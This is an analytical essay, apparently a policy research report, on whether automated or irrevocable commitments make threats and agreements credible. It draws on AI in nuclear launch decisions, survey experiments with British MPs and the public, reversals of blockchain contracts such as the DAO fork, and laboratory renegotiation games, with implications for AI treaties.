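In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States consider a dead hand of its own. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. In their proposal, an AI system would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) rejects the idea that leaders would automate a launch but agrees that they have less time to decide. It warns that hypersonic weapons cut the traditional decision time from roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

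Critics of automated launch reply that responding faster doesn't help if the alarm is false. Schwartz and Horowitz list the main dangers, including sensors that fail, rivals who hack the system and machines that act before anyone can correct them. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city in a mistaken nuclear strike could not be reversed. Scharre adds that nobody has data from real nuclear wars on which to train an AI system, so the system might seem reliable throughout peacetime and fail in the first real crisis.

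Even some advocates of AI in nuclear command would not automate the launch. Sarah Mineiro, who argued against Scharre in the CSIS debate, supported using AI almost everywhere in the system except to release weapons without human oversight. She wanted computers to analyse sensor data faster so that the president would have more time to think. Her proposal addresses the shortage of time that worried Lowther and McGiffin but leaves the decision with a person.

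A government can also make the response less urgent. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had come to rely on mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and that a tenth of its original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. Horowitz similarly argues that the more confident a state is that it could strike back after an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. By this reasoning, the United States, with its submarines, has little need of a dead hand, while a state with a small or exposed arsenal would be more tempted to build one.

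### Promises to keep people in control

Horowitz reports that France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, Section 1638 of the American defence act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no such pledge.

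These promises are easy to revise. Congress can amend or repeal its own law, and either president's successor can abandon a joint statement without a notice period or penalty. The credibility of the promises therefore depends on whether governments would want to break them.

AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed so easily to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control because neither would ever have considered giving it to a machine. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. If this is right, the pledge is believable mainly because neither country gives up anything by keeping it.

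The Soviet case suggests more caution. The leaders in Moscow were not eager to give up power, yet by Surikov's account a senior party official approved his automatic trigger before Akhromeev stopped it. Their fear of a sudden strike was enough to make them take the idea seriously. Leaders may also see an advantage in automation if it makes their threats more persuasive, and Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to test whether it does.

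A state that automates retaliation to intimidate a rival has to reveal the system, which makes the broken promise public, but a state that only wants to be sure of retaliating can automate in secret, as the Soviet Union nearly did. Outsiders would struggle to detect the change, because satellite images of a bunker don't show whether the officer inside can stop the launch. Even the people who worked on Perimeter gave conflicting accounts of whether anyone had to press a button.

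A government could also technically keep its promise while giving up most of the control. Scharre cited the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators were nominally in charge but did not understand what the automation was doing, and people can trust such systems too readily. A rule that required only a human in the loop would have permitted Perimeter even if its crew just carried out mechanical steps. To rule that out, a pledge would have to specify what the officer must know, how long they have to decide, and that their refusal stops the launch.

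## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

History gives little evidence on whether a nuclear threat becomes more persuasive when a machine controls it, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, the country it might have deterred. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. They described a Russian nuclear threat to members of the public and members of Parliament (MPs), and varied whether people or a computer would carry it out.

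The researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data. Based on Schelling's argument for handing a threat to an agent nobody can dissuade, they expected people to find the automated threat more believable and to be more willing to give in. They also expected automation to have some drawbacks for Russia, including more British support for military spending and a greater fear of accidents.

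### What respondents read

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his forces have invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a fellow NATO member. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that all participants began with a vague warning. Putin told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops but did not mention nuclear weapons.

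Respondents then read a second version, in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In Study 1, half read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the attack, and that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. In both cases, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated case, they also confirmed that the system was on.

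Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, which measures how credible the threat is. On a seven-point scale, they rated how much they would support Britain crossing it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 MPs |
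| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Did the text name who decides in the end? | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear threats each person read | One | One | Both |
| Did automation make the threat more believable? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it raise the perceived risk of an accident? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No |

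### The public's answers

In Study 1, automation nearly doubled strong opposition to crossing the line, from 10.9 to 20 per cent. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's duty to defend Estonia and to suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

Much of the threat's effect came from its explicit wording rather than automation. After the vague warning, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, whether automated or not, 56 per cent thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

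Automation seemed to do Russia little additional harm. It did not significantly increase respondents' sense of threat, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a nuclear threat pushes these attitudes close to their limits even without automation.

### Removing the last word

Schwartz and Horowitz worried that the wording of Study 1 had biased its results. A real launch system might well include an override, but respondents had read that the computer would make the final decision. In Study 2 they deleted that sentence, along with the matching one about Putin. The text still described a completely automated response, but it no longer ruled out someone stopping it.

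This difference in wording is the closest any of the three studies comes to varying a revision right. Under the first wording, nobody can withdraw the threat once the machine is running, whereas under the second, Putin may be able to. Automation still made the threat more believable in Study 2. Its estimated effect on willingness to cross the line was still negative, but the estimate was less precise and could be due to chance.

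This could also apply to machine-enforced agreements. People may believe an automatic threat even when its maker might be able to cancel it, but give in more readily when the maker can't. An override would then weaken the agreement without destroying its credibility.

The comparison is too weak to support that lesson. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the two wordings on separate samples recruited five months apart, without randomly assigning people to a wording, so a difference in the respondents or in the news could explain the change. They also altered both versions of the threat at once, and respondents who read nothing about an override may have assumed there wasn't one.

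If one study finds a statistically significant effect and another does not, that alone does not show that the effects differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that Study 1 had found a shift of 0.30 on the seven-point scale with a standard error of 0.13, and Study 2 a shift of 0.18 with a standard error of 0.11. Only the larger shift would be significant, but the difference of 0.12 between them would have a standard error of 0.17 and could easily be due to chance.

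A later summary gives some reason to doubt that the deleted sentence mattered for belief. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) reports that automation made "over 1,000 British citizens" over 13 points more likely to believe the threat. It does not name the study, but the sample size fits Study 2 better than Study 1. If the figure comes from Study 2, the effect on belief was at least as large as in Study 1, even though the text left room for an override.

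### The MPs' answers

The MPs read Study 2's wording. Because there were so few MPs, each read the vague warning first, then both nuclear threats in random order. The figures below are averages, and a higher number in the last row means more opposition to crossing the line.

| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
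| Chance of nuclear use by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out the automated and non-automated threats, but the share who would cross the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a net change of ten or eleven people. This result counts against the idea that a threat must be irrevocable to make people back down, because the survey text had not said that the computer's decision would be final.

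The 9-point fall comes from sorting the MPs into supporters and everyone else. By that measure, automation accounts for about two-thirds of the total drop in support between the vague warning and the automated threat. But on the full seven-point scale, it accounts for about a third, and the explicit mention of nuclear weapons accounts for the rest.

The result on the full scale may also miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance at about 4 per cent, but they appear to have counted only gaps in the direction they predicted. Counting both directions would double the figure to 8 per cent. The published article gives a probability of about 2 per cent for the 9-point fall.

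### Why MPs might back down from a threat they find no more likely

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. They might then have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that someone unsure whether God exists should believe anyway, since the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

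The comparison doesn't quite work. If the possible loss is infinite, an MP should back down at 38.5 per cent as well as at 39.1, whoever controls the missiles. Uncertainty alone doesn't change the expected loss either, because an MP who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10 or 68 per cent faces the same average risk as one who is sure it is 39. The explanation works only if MPs dislike not knowing the odds. Many people do, but the survey collected a single estimate from each MP and didn't measure how confident they were in it.

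The other, political explanation is that an MP who wants to abandon Estonia may find it easier to defend that choice to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary threat from Putin. If this is right, automation can change a government's actions without changing its beliefs. It might also help a government keep an unpopular agreement, since ministers could tell voters that breaking it would trigger a fine they could not prevent. The data do not directly support either explanation.

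The public found automation more credible, but MPs did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better, though they concede that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. They also think MPs may expect a government to test such a system thoroughly, which would explain why automation did not significantly raise MPs' fear of accidents.

### A stronger threat and a weaker assurance

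A threat works by making defiance more dangerous than compliance, so fear of accidents matters whether the target defies or complies. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear attack by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and by over 13 points if it did not. On those figures, complying reduced the perceived danger no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one.

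The MPs' averages show the same pattern. With the ordinary threat, holding back lowered the estimated chance of a nuclear attack from 38.5 to 26.3 per cent, or by about 12 percentage points. With the automated threat, it lowered the estimate by about 11 points, so the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs was slightly weaker.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents could help Russia, because a frightened target may back down sooner. That makes sense if respondents expected Russia to switch the machine off once NATO gave way. If they expected it to stay on, they would still be exposed to the same faults after NATO gave way.

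*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought them more prone to error than weapons under human control. A machine-enforced agreement would therefore benefit from a trusted way to correct mistakes, even if it slightly weakened the threat.

### From a survey to an agreement

Russia's threat in the scenario is one-sided, since Estonia's allies have agreed to nothing and Russia gives up nothing if they comply. An agreement to stop a race also needs each side to believe the other's promise of restraint. None of the three studies tested whether a machine makes promises more believable, and a respondent who feared Putin's computer could still refuse to sign a treaty enforced by a similar one.

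The theory may not apply far beyond nuclear weapons. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that when two states can heavily damage each other, autonomous weapons will change their crises relatively little, and credible signals will still have to be costly. But that argument concerns drones, whereas automated launch works by making it harder for a leader to avoid a catastrophe.

The survey also removed the hardest practical problem, which is convincing the target that the machine is running. Respondents were told that two intelligence services had confirmed it, but a real target would be uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state would be unlikely to share the system's source code, in case an enemy found a weakness. If automated threats work, a state also has a reason to claim falsely that it has automated its missiles.

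They argue that a claim can have an effect without being certain, and that people might believe it of a government that was losing a war or did not trust its own generals. But doubt would probably shrink the effect considerably. If a target thought there was a one-in-four chance that the machine was on, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12.3-point effect would fall to about 3 points. A target that agreed with AI Frontiers that other dangers are more realistic than AI launching nuclear weapons might respond even less.

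Answers to a questionnaire are also a poor guide to decisions in a crisis, because the respondents had no allies or advisers to consult and no responsibility for what followed. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that public opinion constrains leaders, citing experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. *Out of the Loop* also cites a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which elites and the public almost always responded in the same direction. However, the MPs that Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed differed from the public on whether automation made the threat credible at all.

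A few weeks after the MPs took the survey, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz think their results contradict him, since explicit threats made MPs somewhat less willing to fight. But a prime minister has reasons to sound firm in public, while MPs risk nothing by sounding cautious in a survey. Schwartz and Horowitz also call the effects "meaningful but modest" and note that many people did not change their minds.

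### An experiment that varies the override

A direct test would keep the scenario fixed and randomly assign each respondent to one of four versions.

| Who can stop the launch once the trigger occurs | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Putin must order the launch himself | An ordinary threat |
| The launch is automatic, and Putin has ten minutes to cancel it | Automation with unilateral revision |
| The launch is automatic, and the text does not mention an override | What people assume |
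| The launch is automatic, and nobody can cancel it | Automation without revision |

Comparing the second and fourth versions would isolate the effect of the override, because both involve the same machine. Respondents would answer the original questions and give a range for each estimate, which would test whether MPs back down because they are unsure. The key measure would be how much more dangerous crossing the line seems than complying. If an override lowered the perceived danger of crossing by 5 points and that of complying by 10, people would have more reason to comply.

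The test would need more people than the original studies had. If estimates vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, 400 people per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two versions. Detecting a 4-point difference with the same probability would take almost 900 people per version, or about 3,500 in all.

To make these experiments relevant to AI agreements, researchers would have to replace the nuclear threat with a treaty under which chips shut down in any country that exceeds a limit on training. They could also vary whether the offending state alone, all the parties together or nobody could cancel a shutdown. Respondents would judge whether the rival would comply and whether their own country should sign. The second question matters because people can believe that a treaty would bind a rival and still reject it for their own country.

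## Blockchain contracts that were reversed after the fact

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people to imagine an automatic response that might be impossible to cancel. Since the Ethereum network opened in 2015, people have entrusted real money to programs of this kind on blockchains.

Each computer in a blockchain network, called a node, keeps a copy of the network's record of who owns what. When somebody sends a smart contract a message that meets its conditions, every node runs the contract's program and updates its copy, so the payment does not depend on the payer's cooperation. To alter an old entry, a party would have to redo the computing work behind it and every later entry faster than the rest of the network adds new ones, which takes a majority of the network's computing power. In networks that instead give voting power to people who lock up coins as a stake, it would take a majority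 of the staked coins. Neither the parties nor a judge can normally stop the program or change the record, so supporters call the terms irrevocable.

### A penalty that no court can stop

In *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, Holden and Malani (2019) argued that blockchain could prevent hold-up, in which one party demands better terms after the other has spent money on something useful only within their deal. In their main example, an American company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each plus two cents per salmon and shipped them to Alaska. The fishermen then refused to work for less than $100 plus two cents, and the company gave in. A trial court upheld the new terms, but an appeals court rejected them. The fishermen may have had a fair complaint about their nets, and a court that cannot tell extortion from a real change in circumstances will sometimes decide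 wrongly. A company that expects such errors has less reason to pay for the voyage.

A large penalty for departing from the original contract would discourage hold-up. But the parties could renegotiate to avoid a penalty owed to an outsider, and courts often refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the actual damage. Holden and Malani imagined a machine that would hold a party's cash and burn it if the party departed from the contract. A dead-hand switch would also burn the cash if anyone, including a court, tried to turn the machine off.

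They proposed a cheaper version, a smart contract that would send the penalty to randomly generated accounts and publish the keys, so that strangers would rush to take the money. If one party lost a penalty of 100 and a court then ordered the other party to pay it damages D, the program could cancel the relief by raising the penalty to 100 + D.

The scheme works only if the program controls enough of the parties' money and can monitor their other dealings, since they could otherwise obey the first contract and undo it with a second. Holden and Malani would give the program access to the parties' bank accounts and messages, but they concede that it could not monitor what their employees say in person. They also warn that it would penalize honest mistakes, such as sending an email too soon. They would rule out renegotiation altogether only where the parties expect to lose more from hold-up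 than from inflexibility.

The most important condition concerns the network. Holden and Malani wrote that nobody could undo the payments without a majority of its computing power or tokens, and that a court has neither. Ethereum's users had assembled such a majority three years before the paper appeared. Holden and Malani had both worked as consultants to a blockchain startup, and Malani advised another blockchain company, but they said that neither tie affected the argument.

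### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker found that the contract paid out money before updating the account's balance, and used a program that requested another payment each time it received one, before the balance changed. *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications* (2018) puts the loss at $50 million, and Fortune (2017) at $60 million. According to course notes by Osterrieder (2025), the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, fell by a third within hours, and someone writing as the attacker argued in an open letter that following the code's rules was not theft.

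The DAO's own rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. Fortune (2016) reported that volunteers used hacking methods themselves during that time to rescue some of the fund. The first official plan was a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules that would have frozen the stolen ether. Szilágyi (2016) put it to the community on 24 June in *DAO Wars*. Developers dropped the plan after finding that it would expose the network to a different attack, and turned to a hard fork, a change of rules that splits the network unless everyone adopts it.

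*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) specified the software change on 15 July. The new software would contain a list of The DAO's accounts and the accounts that had split off from it. When the ledger reached block 1,920,000 about five days later, the software would move all the ether in those accounts to a recovery contract, without needing the attacker's signature. Investors could then withdraw one ether for every 100 DAO tokens they held.

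An online poll called carbonvote, which weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter held, decided whether the main software would apply the fork by default. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that 87.28 per cent of the vote was in favour. Osterrieder puts turnout at 5.5 per cent of all ether, which would mean that holders of less than 5 per cent of all ether approved the change. Users could still reject the fork by choosing a different setting.

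Miners, who ran the computers that added entries to the ledger, had more influence over the outcome. The majority for the fork grew partly because miners expected it to grow. In the mining pool Ethpool, 65 per cent of the computing power that voted opposed the fork. The pool joined it anyway, because the larger pools were joining and it did not want its members to earn coins on a chain that others would abandon.

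The fork took effect on 20 July. Ethereum's creator, Buterin (2016), reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether, including what the volunteers had rescued, and that roughly 85 per cent of miners were working on the new chain. Investors had already recovered about 4.5 million ether.

Wilcke's specification left the earlier transactions on record and changed who controlled particular balances from one block onward. This was narrower than what other accounts describe. Fortune called it a full rollback, and *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications* says that it discarded legitimate transactions.

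A minority kept the old chain, on which the attacker still had the ether. They called it Ethereum Classic and issued a declaration of independence in defence of an immutable ledger. Buterin's *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) explained that anyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both chains. People who opposed the revision could therefore carry on under the old terms.

### Cetus

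On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network. Sui's validators process transactions and have voting power in proportion to the coins staked with them. They stopped processing transactions from the attacker's accounts, which trapped $162 million. The attacker had already moved about $61 million to Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, and Sui's validators had no power over it there.

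Freezing the money did not return it, because only the attacker could sign a transfer. Cetus asked for a vote on changing the network's software to let another address make one specified transaction from each of the attacker's two accounts. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out the voting procedure. Voting opened on 27 May for up to seven days but could close after two if the remaining votes could not change the result. Validators could vote yes, no or abstain, and could not change their votes. People who had staked coins could influence the result by moving them to a validator they agreed with.

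The proposal would pass if more than half of the eligible stake voted yes or no, and the yes votes outweighed the no votes. Yes votes from slightly more than a quarter of the stake could therefore have been enough to seize the money. In fact, validators holding 90.9 per cent of the stake voted in favour. Jakobson reported in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that voting ended on 29 May.

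The recovered money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures to make a payment. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec each held two keys. The Foundation excluded its own stake from the vote to stay neutral, but it organised the vote, held keys to the wallet and lent Cetus money to cover the remaining losses.

Validators froze the accounts before anyone had voted. Their power resembled the right to halt a rival's chips, with a vote afterwards on what should happen. Without the quick freeze, the funds might have been gone before a vote could be held.

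### Parity

Ethereum's users did not rescue the owners of Parity wallets that were frozen in November 2017. The company Parity supplied wallets that needed several people's signatures, and many of them relied on one shared program. A user known as devops199 became the owner of that program by running a setup step that Parity had left undone, then triggered its self-destruct function. The wallets that relied on it could no longer send money. According to the law firm Proskauer, somebody had publicly pointed out the flaw in August and recommended that Parity run the step itself.

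More than half a million ether was frozen, which Hacking Distributed (2017) valued at $242 million in December 2017. Parity proposed four versions of a rule change that would let a new program replace a deleted one. Another proposal, *EIP-999*, would have restored only the deleted program. But the ether was still frozen in March 2019, when its value had fallen to about $62 million (Wieczner, 2019, *Ethereum Fork Could Help Restore Frozen Parity Cryptocurrency*).

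| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity, 2017 | Cetus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Theft through a flaw in the contract | Deletion of a shared program | Theft from an exchange |
| Money within the network's reach | About 12 million ether | Over 500,000 ether | $162 million |
| Was there a deadline? | Yes, several weeks | No | Not once validators froze it |
| Outcome | Hard fork after 33 days | No rescue by March 2019 | Approved after 7 days |

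Parity's users lost access to far more money than the attacker took from The DAO, so the dollar value of the loss does not explain the difference. But the DAO fork moved over 20 times as much ether as was frozen at Parity, and therefore affected a much larger share of the network's currency. Parity's ether was also in no danger of theft, so its users had no deadline they could use to press others for a decision.

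Hacking Distributed warned that reviving deleted contracts could create security problems, because people who had relied on a deletion might find different code in its place. One opponent of *EIP-999* argued that Parity had designed its wallets to depend permanently on the program, and objected to special treatment for people with a lot of money. This opponent also promised to maintain a chain without the change if the proposal advanced, a believable threat after Ethereum Classic. Three cases are too few to show which of these reasons mattered most.

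### Who held the right to revise

The code bound the individual parties. The DAO's investors could not recall their money, Cetus could not take back its own, and Parity's customers could not open their wallets, even though nobody else had a claim to what was inside. In the DAO and Cetus rescues, a large coalition outside the contract changed the outcome the code had produced. The coalition could do this because the people who ran the network could agree to run different software, although no contract granted it that right.

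The network's operators made this revision jointly, and most of them need not have been parties to the contract. Neither the attackers nor anyone else who had dealt with the contract and preferred the outcome its code had produced could veto the revision. Holden and Malani's condition can therefore hold against every party and every court and still fail against the network as a whole.

Holden and Malani's argument is still plausible for an ordinary commercial contract. Two companies that regretted a penalty would struggle to persuade thousands of strangers to change the ledger. Both rescues reversed a theft, which is easier to justify than helping two parties escape a penalty they had chosen. If the program scattered the money among strangers, as Holden and Malani suggest, and they quickly moved it to other networks, even a willing majority could do little. Moving to another network protected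 the $61 million that left Sui, whereas The DAO's delay left time for a rescue.

A treaty deposit might be harder to protect, because it would be large enough to attract attention. Suppose that the chance of a reversal rises with the size of the penalty c, and equals c/20. The expected penalty is then

c × (1 − c/20),

which reaches its maximum of 5 at a penalty of 10. A penalty of 16 would deter no better than one of 4, since both have an expected value of 3.2. The figures are invented, but if larger penalties do make a rescue more likely, the parties cannot always strengthen a commitment by increasing the deposit.

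Revisions may also be more common than these famous cases suggest. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Defining DLT Immutability*, interviewed seven node operators from Cosmos, a family of linked blockchains that has had several prominent rewrites. They concluded that the ledgers have only "Practical Immutability", which lasts until a governance process that users regard as legitimate decides to change the ledger. One operator had run some upgrades without knowing that they changed the ledger.

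These operators often held a power they could not use well. Some never checked an upgrade's code, and one said developers sometimes released it only a few hours beforehand. Another thought objecting would make no difference. But one reviewed about 90 per cent of upgrades and would refuse any whose code the developers withheld. Most of the others lacked a meaningful revision right, which requires that its holders can understand a change and decide in time. However, these seven people are a small and unusual sample, since they came from networks known for rewrites.

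### Whether the reversals cost trust

Ethereum prospered after the fork. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) calls the fork a success and notes that Ethereum was still the second-largest blockchain by market value, while about 15 per cent of those involved in the decision had stayed with the original chain. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* includes the view that the episode strengthened Ethereum's "social layer", the human side of its governance. Sui's validators were willing to do something similar nine years later, which also suggests that they did not regard the fork as a disaster.

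Ethereum's growth is weak evidence that the fork increased trust, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the fork. Ethereum Classic is a poor comparison because the Ethereum Foundation committed its resources to the forked chain within a week of the split. Users may have forgiven the fork because they valued Ethereum's software, or they may have come to expect that there would not be another. The refusal to rescue Parity's customers would have encouraged that expectation.

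But the fork drove away people who had wanted a ledger that nobody could change. *Violable Contracts and Governance for Blockchain Applications* argues that the fork's success undermined the main reason for having a blockchain. The fork also invited requests for more forks. Within days of the Parity accident, the press was asking whether Ethereum would fork again.

Critics also objected to who had made the decision. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes how a fairly small group with technical and economic influence intervened in an emergency, and how miners, exchanges and users then ratified the intervention by adopting it. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* asks who would be responsible if voters approved a fork because of false information.

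Such a power can threaten people who have stolen nothing. In one of Lynham and Goodell's interviews, an operator described a network where the majority voted to take tokens from an account because its owner had too much voting power. The operator regarded the vote as a social attack, but still accepted that the majority's decision had to stand. A user who feared such a vote would have less reason to trust the network, even if it had previously returned stolen money to its owners.

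### A ledger shared by states

A treaty between two powers would have no large group of neutral miners. If each government ran half of the nodes on a private ledger, neither could change the record alone, but they could change it together, just as parties to an ordinary treaty can revise it by agreement.

They could use a public blockchain instead, but Holden and Malani's condition is much less secure against a superpower than against a court. A government could buy tokens, rent computing power or give orders to the companies that run nodes on its territory. Before the DAO fork, somebody paid miners well above the usual rate to direct their machines to Ethpool and vote against the fork. That attempt failed, but a state would have far more money to spend.

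Blockchain nodes can also verify only what is on the ledger. They could confirm that ether had left The DAO, but somebody would have to report whether a laboratory had exceeded a limit on training, and the states would argue about the report. Even if they agreed on a ledger, they might disagree about whether its record was true.

States also can't split a disputed outcome in two. After the DAO fork, people who disagreed could each keep the ledger they preferred, with their old coins on both. Two governments that disagree about whether a shutdown was justified must live with the same result, because the chips are either running or not. Physical events are also harder to reverse than a ledger balance, which a vote can restore in minutes. No vote can rebuild a bombed data centre or take away what a state learned from a forbidden training run. Cash deposits are the closest match to these cases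 among the things an AI treaty might automate, but only while the money stays on the ledger.

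## Laboratory experiments with binding and renegotiable contracts

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same game with and without a chance to renegotiate and compare how often people cheat. They can't make that comparison for the DAO theft, because nobody can repeat it on a version of Ethereum whose users had no way to reverse it. In theory, two players who can talk after a breach will cancel any punishment that would hurt them both.

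### A game in which forgiveness should end cooperation

*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) tests this prediction with a two-period game. Two players each choose a Low, Medium or High price, see each other's choice, and then choose again. In the first period, each player gets 60 if both choose High, but if one chooses Medium when the other chooses High, the first gets 114 and the other gets −24. In the second period, each player does best to match the other's choice. Both get 120 if they match on High, 90 on Medium, and 30 on Low.

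The players can therefore punish a breach by switching to Low in the second period.

| First period | Second period | Total for the player |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an agreement to play High | Both play High | 60 + 120 = 180 |
| Undercuts with Medium | Both play Low | 114 + 30 = 144 |
| Undercuts with Medium | Both play Medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Undercuts with Medium | Both play High | 114 + 120 = 234 |

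Cheating is unprofitable only if it leads to a switch to Low, which also lowers the victim's payoff by 90. If a breach leads to Low with probability p and to High otherwise, cheating yields 234 − 90p, which is less than the 180 from not cheating only when p is above 0.6. Players who can talk between the periods should agree on High regardless of what happened in the first, and if both expect this, neither has a reason to play High in the first period.

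Cooper and Kühn recruited 346 undergraduates at an American university, who played up to 20 rounds for money, each with a new partner. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth only 4 per cent chose High in the first period. From round 11 the rules differed between groups.

| Communication from round 11 | People | Chose High in the first period | Cheated players who then stopped playing High |
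|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | Almost nobody | – |
| Menu of first-period proposals | 68 | Almost nobody by round 20 | 91% |
| Menu that also covers the response to a breach | 74 | 12% in round 20 | 67% |
| Free chat before the game | 64 | 72% in round 20 | 55% |
| Free chat before the game and between periods | 76 | Roughly 80% throughout | 35% |

The figure of 80 per cent is an estimate from the rates of agreement and cheating that Cooper and Kühn report for that group.

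Punishment weakened, as the theory predicts. After one player had cheated, somebody proposed returning to High in 89 per cent of the conversations between periods. Both players then chose High 64 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent when nobody proposed it. In rounds 15 and 16, cheating earned about 35 units more than keeping the agreement.

But cooperation did not collapse. The group that could renegotiate cooperated more than any other, and its cooperation never declined.

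### Rebuke as a punishment

Cooper and Kühn's explanation is that the theory leaves out the rebukes people give to someone who has cheated them. In the group that could talk between periods, 73 per cent of cheated players told the other player off. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." A rebuke does not reduce the victim's payoff, so the players have no reason to renegotiate it away, and the victim can still collect 120 by returning to High.

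The evidence that rebukes deterred anyone is indirect. Of the 76 people in the group, 56 were never rebuked. They cheated on 2 per cent of their agreements and rebuked most of the people who cheated them, which suggests that they thought a rebuke would hurt. The other 20 cheated on 49 per cent of their agreements, and on 52 per cent after being rebuked. This division is partly circular, because people who never cheat give others little reason to rebuke them. Rebukes also often came with a financial punishment. Among cheated players who rebuked the cheater, 42 per cent also stopped playing High, compared with 22 per cent of those who did not rebuke the cheater.

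Experiments with restricted messages support the explanation. In a follow-up, Cooper and Kühn let players who were limited to a fixed menu of messages send a proposal between the periods, but gave them no way to express anger. This neither raised nor lowered cooperation, though cooperation was already too low to fall much. Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, found that messages before a game of several stages increased cooperation, but the effect was significantly smaller when players could also communicate between stages. This result is closer to what the theory predicts. Talk after a breach seems to weaken an agreement when people can only use it to make new offers.

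### Threats that were too weak

The menus also showed that people can fail to make a credible threat even when they have the means. Players whose menu covered the response to a breach threatened punishment in 24 per cent of pairs, compared with 18 per cent in the first chat group. But 90 per cent of their threats were to play Medium, which would still give a cheater 204, more than the 180 from keeping the agreement. People who received such a threat cheated no less than others.

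In free chat before the game, every explicit threat was a threat to play Low, and receiving one reduced the chance of cheating by about 26 percentage points. Receiving a promise of trustworthy behaviour had no significant effect. Cooperation in this group fell until round 17 and then recovered as more people learned to make explicit threats. Two states negotiating a single AI treaty would not have 17 rounds to learn to do this, so they would need to work out beforehand whether the penalty was large enough.

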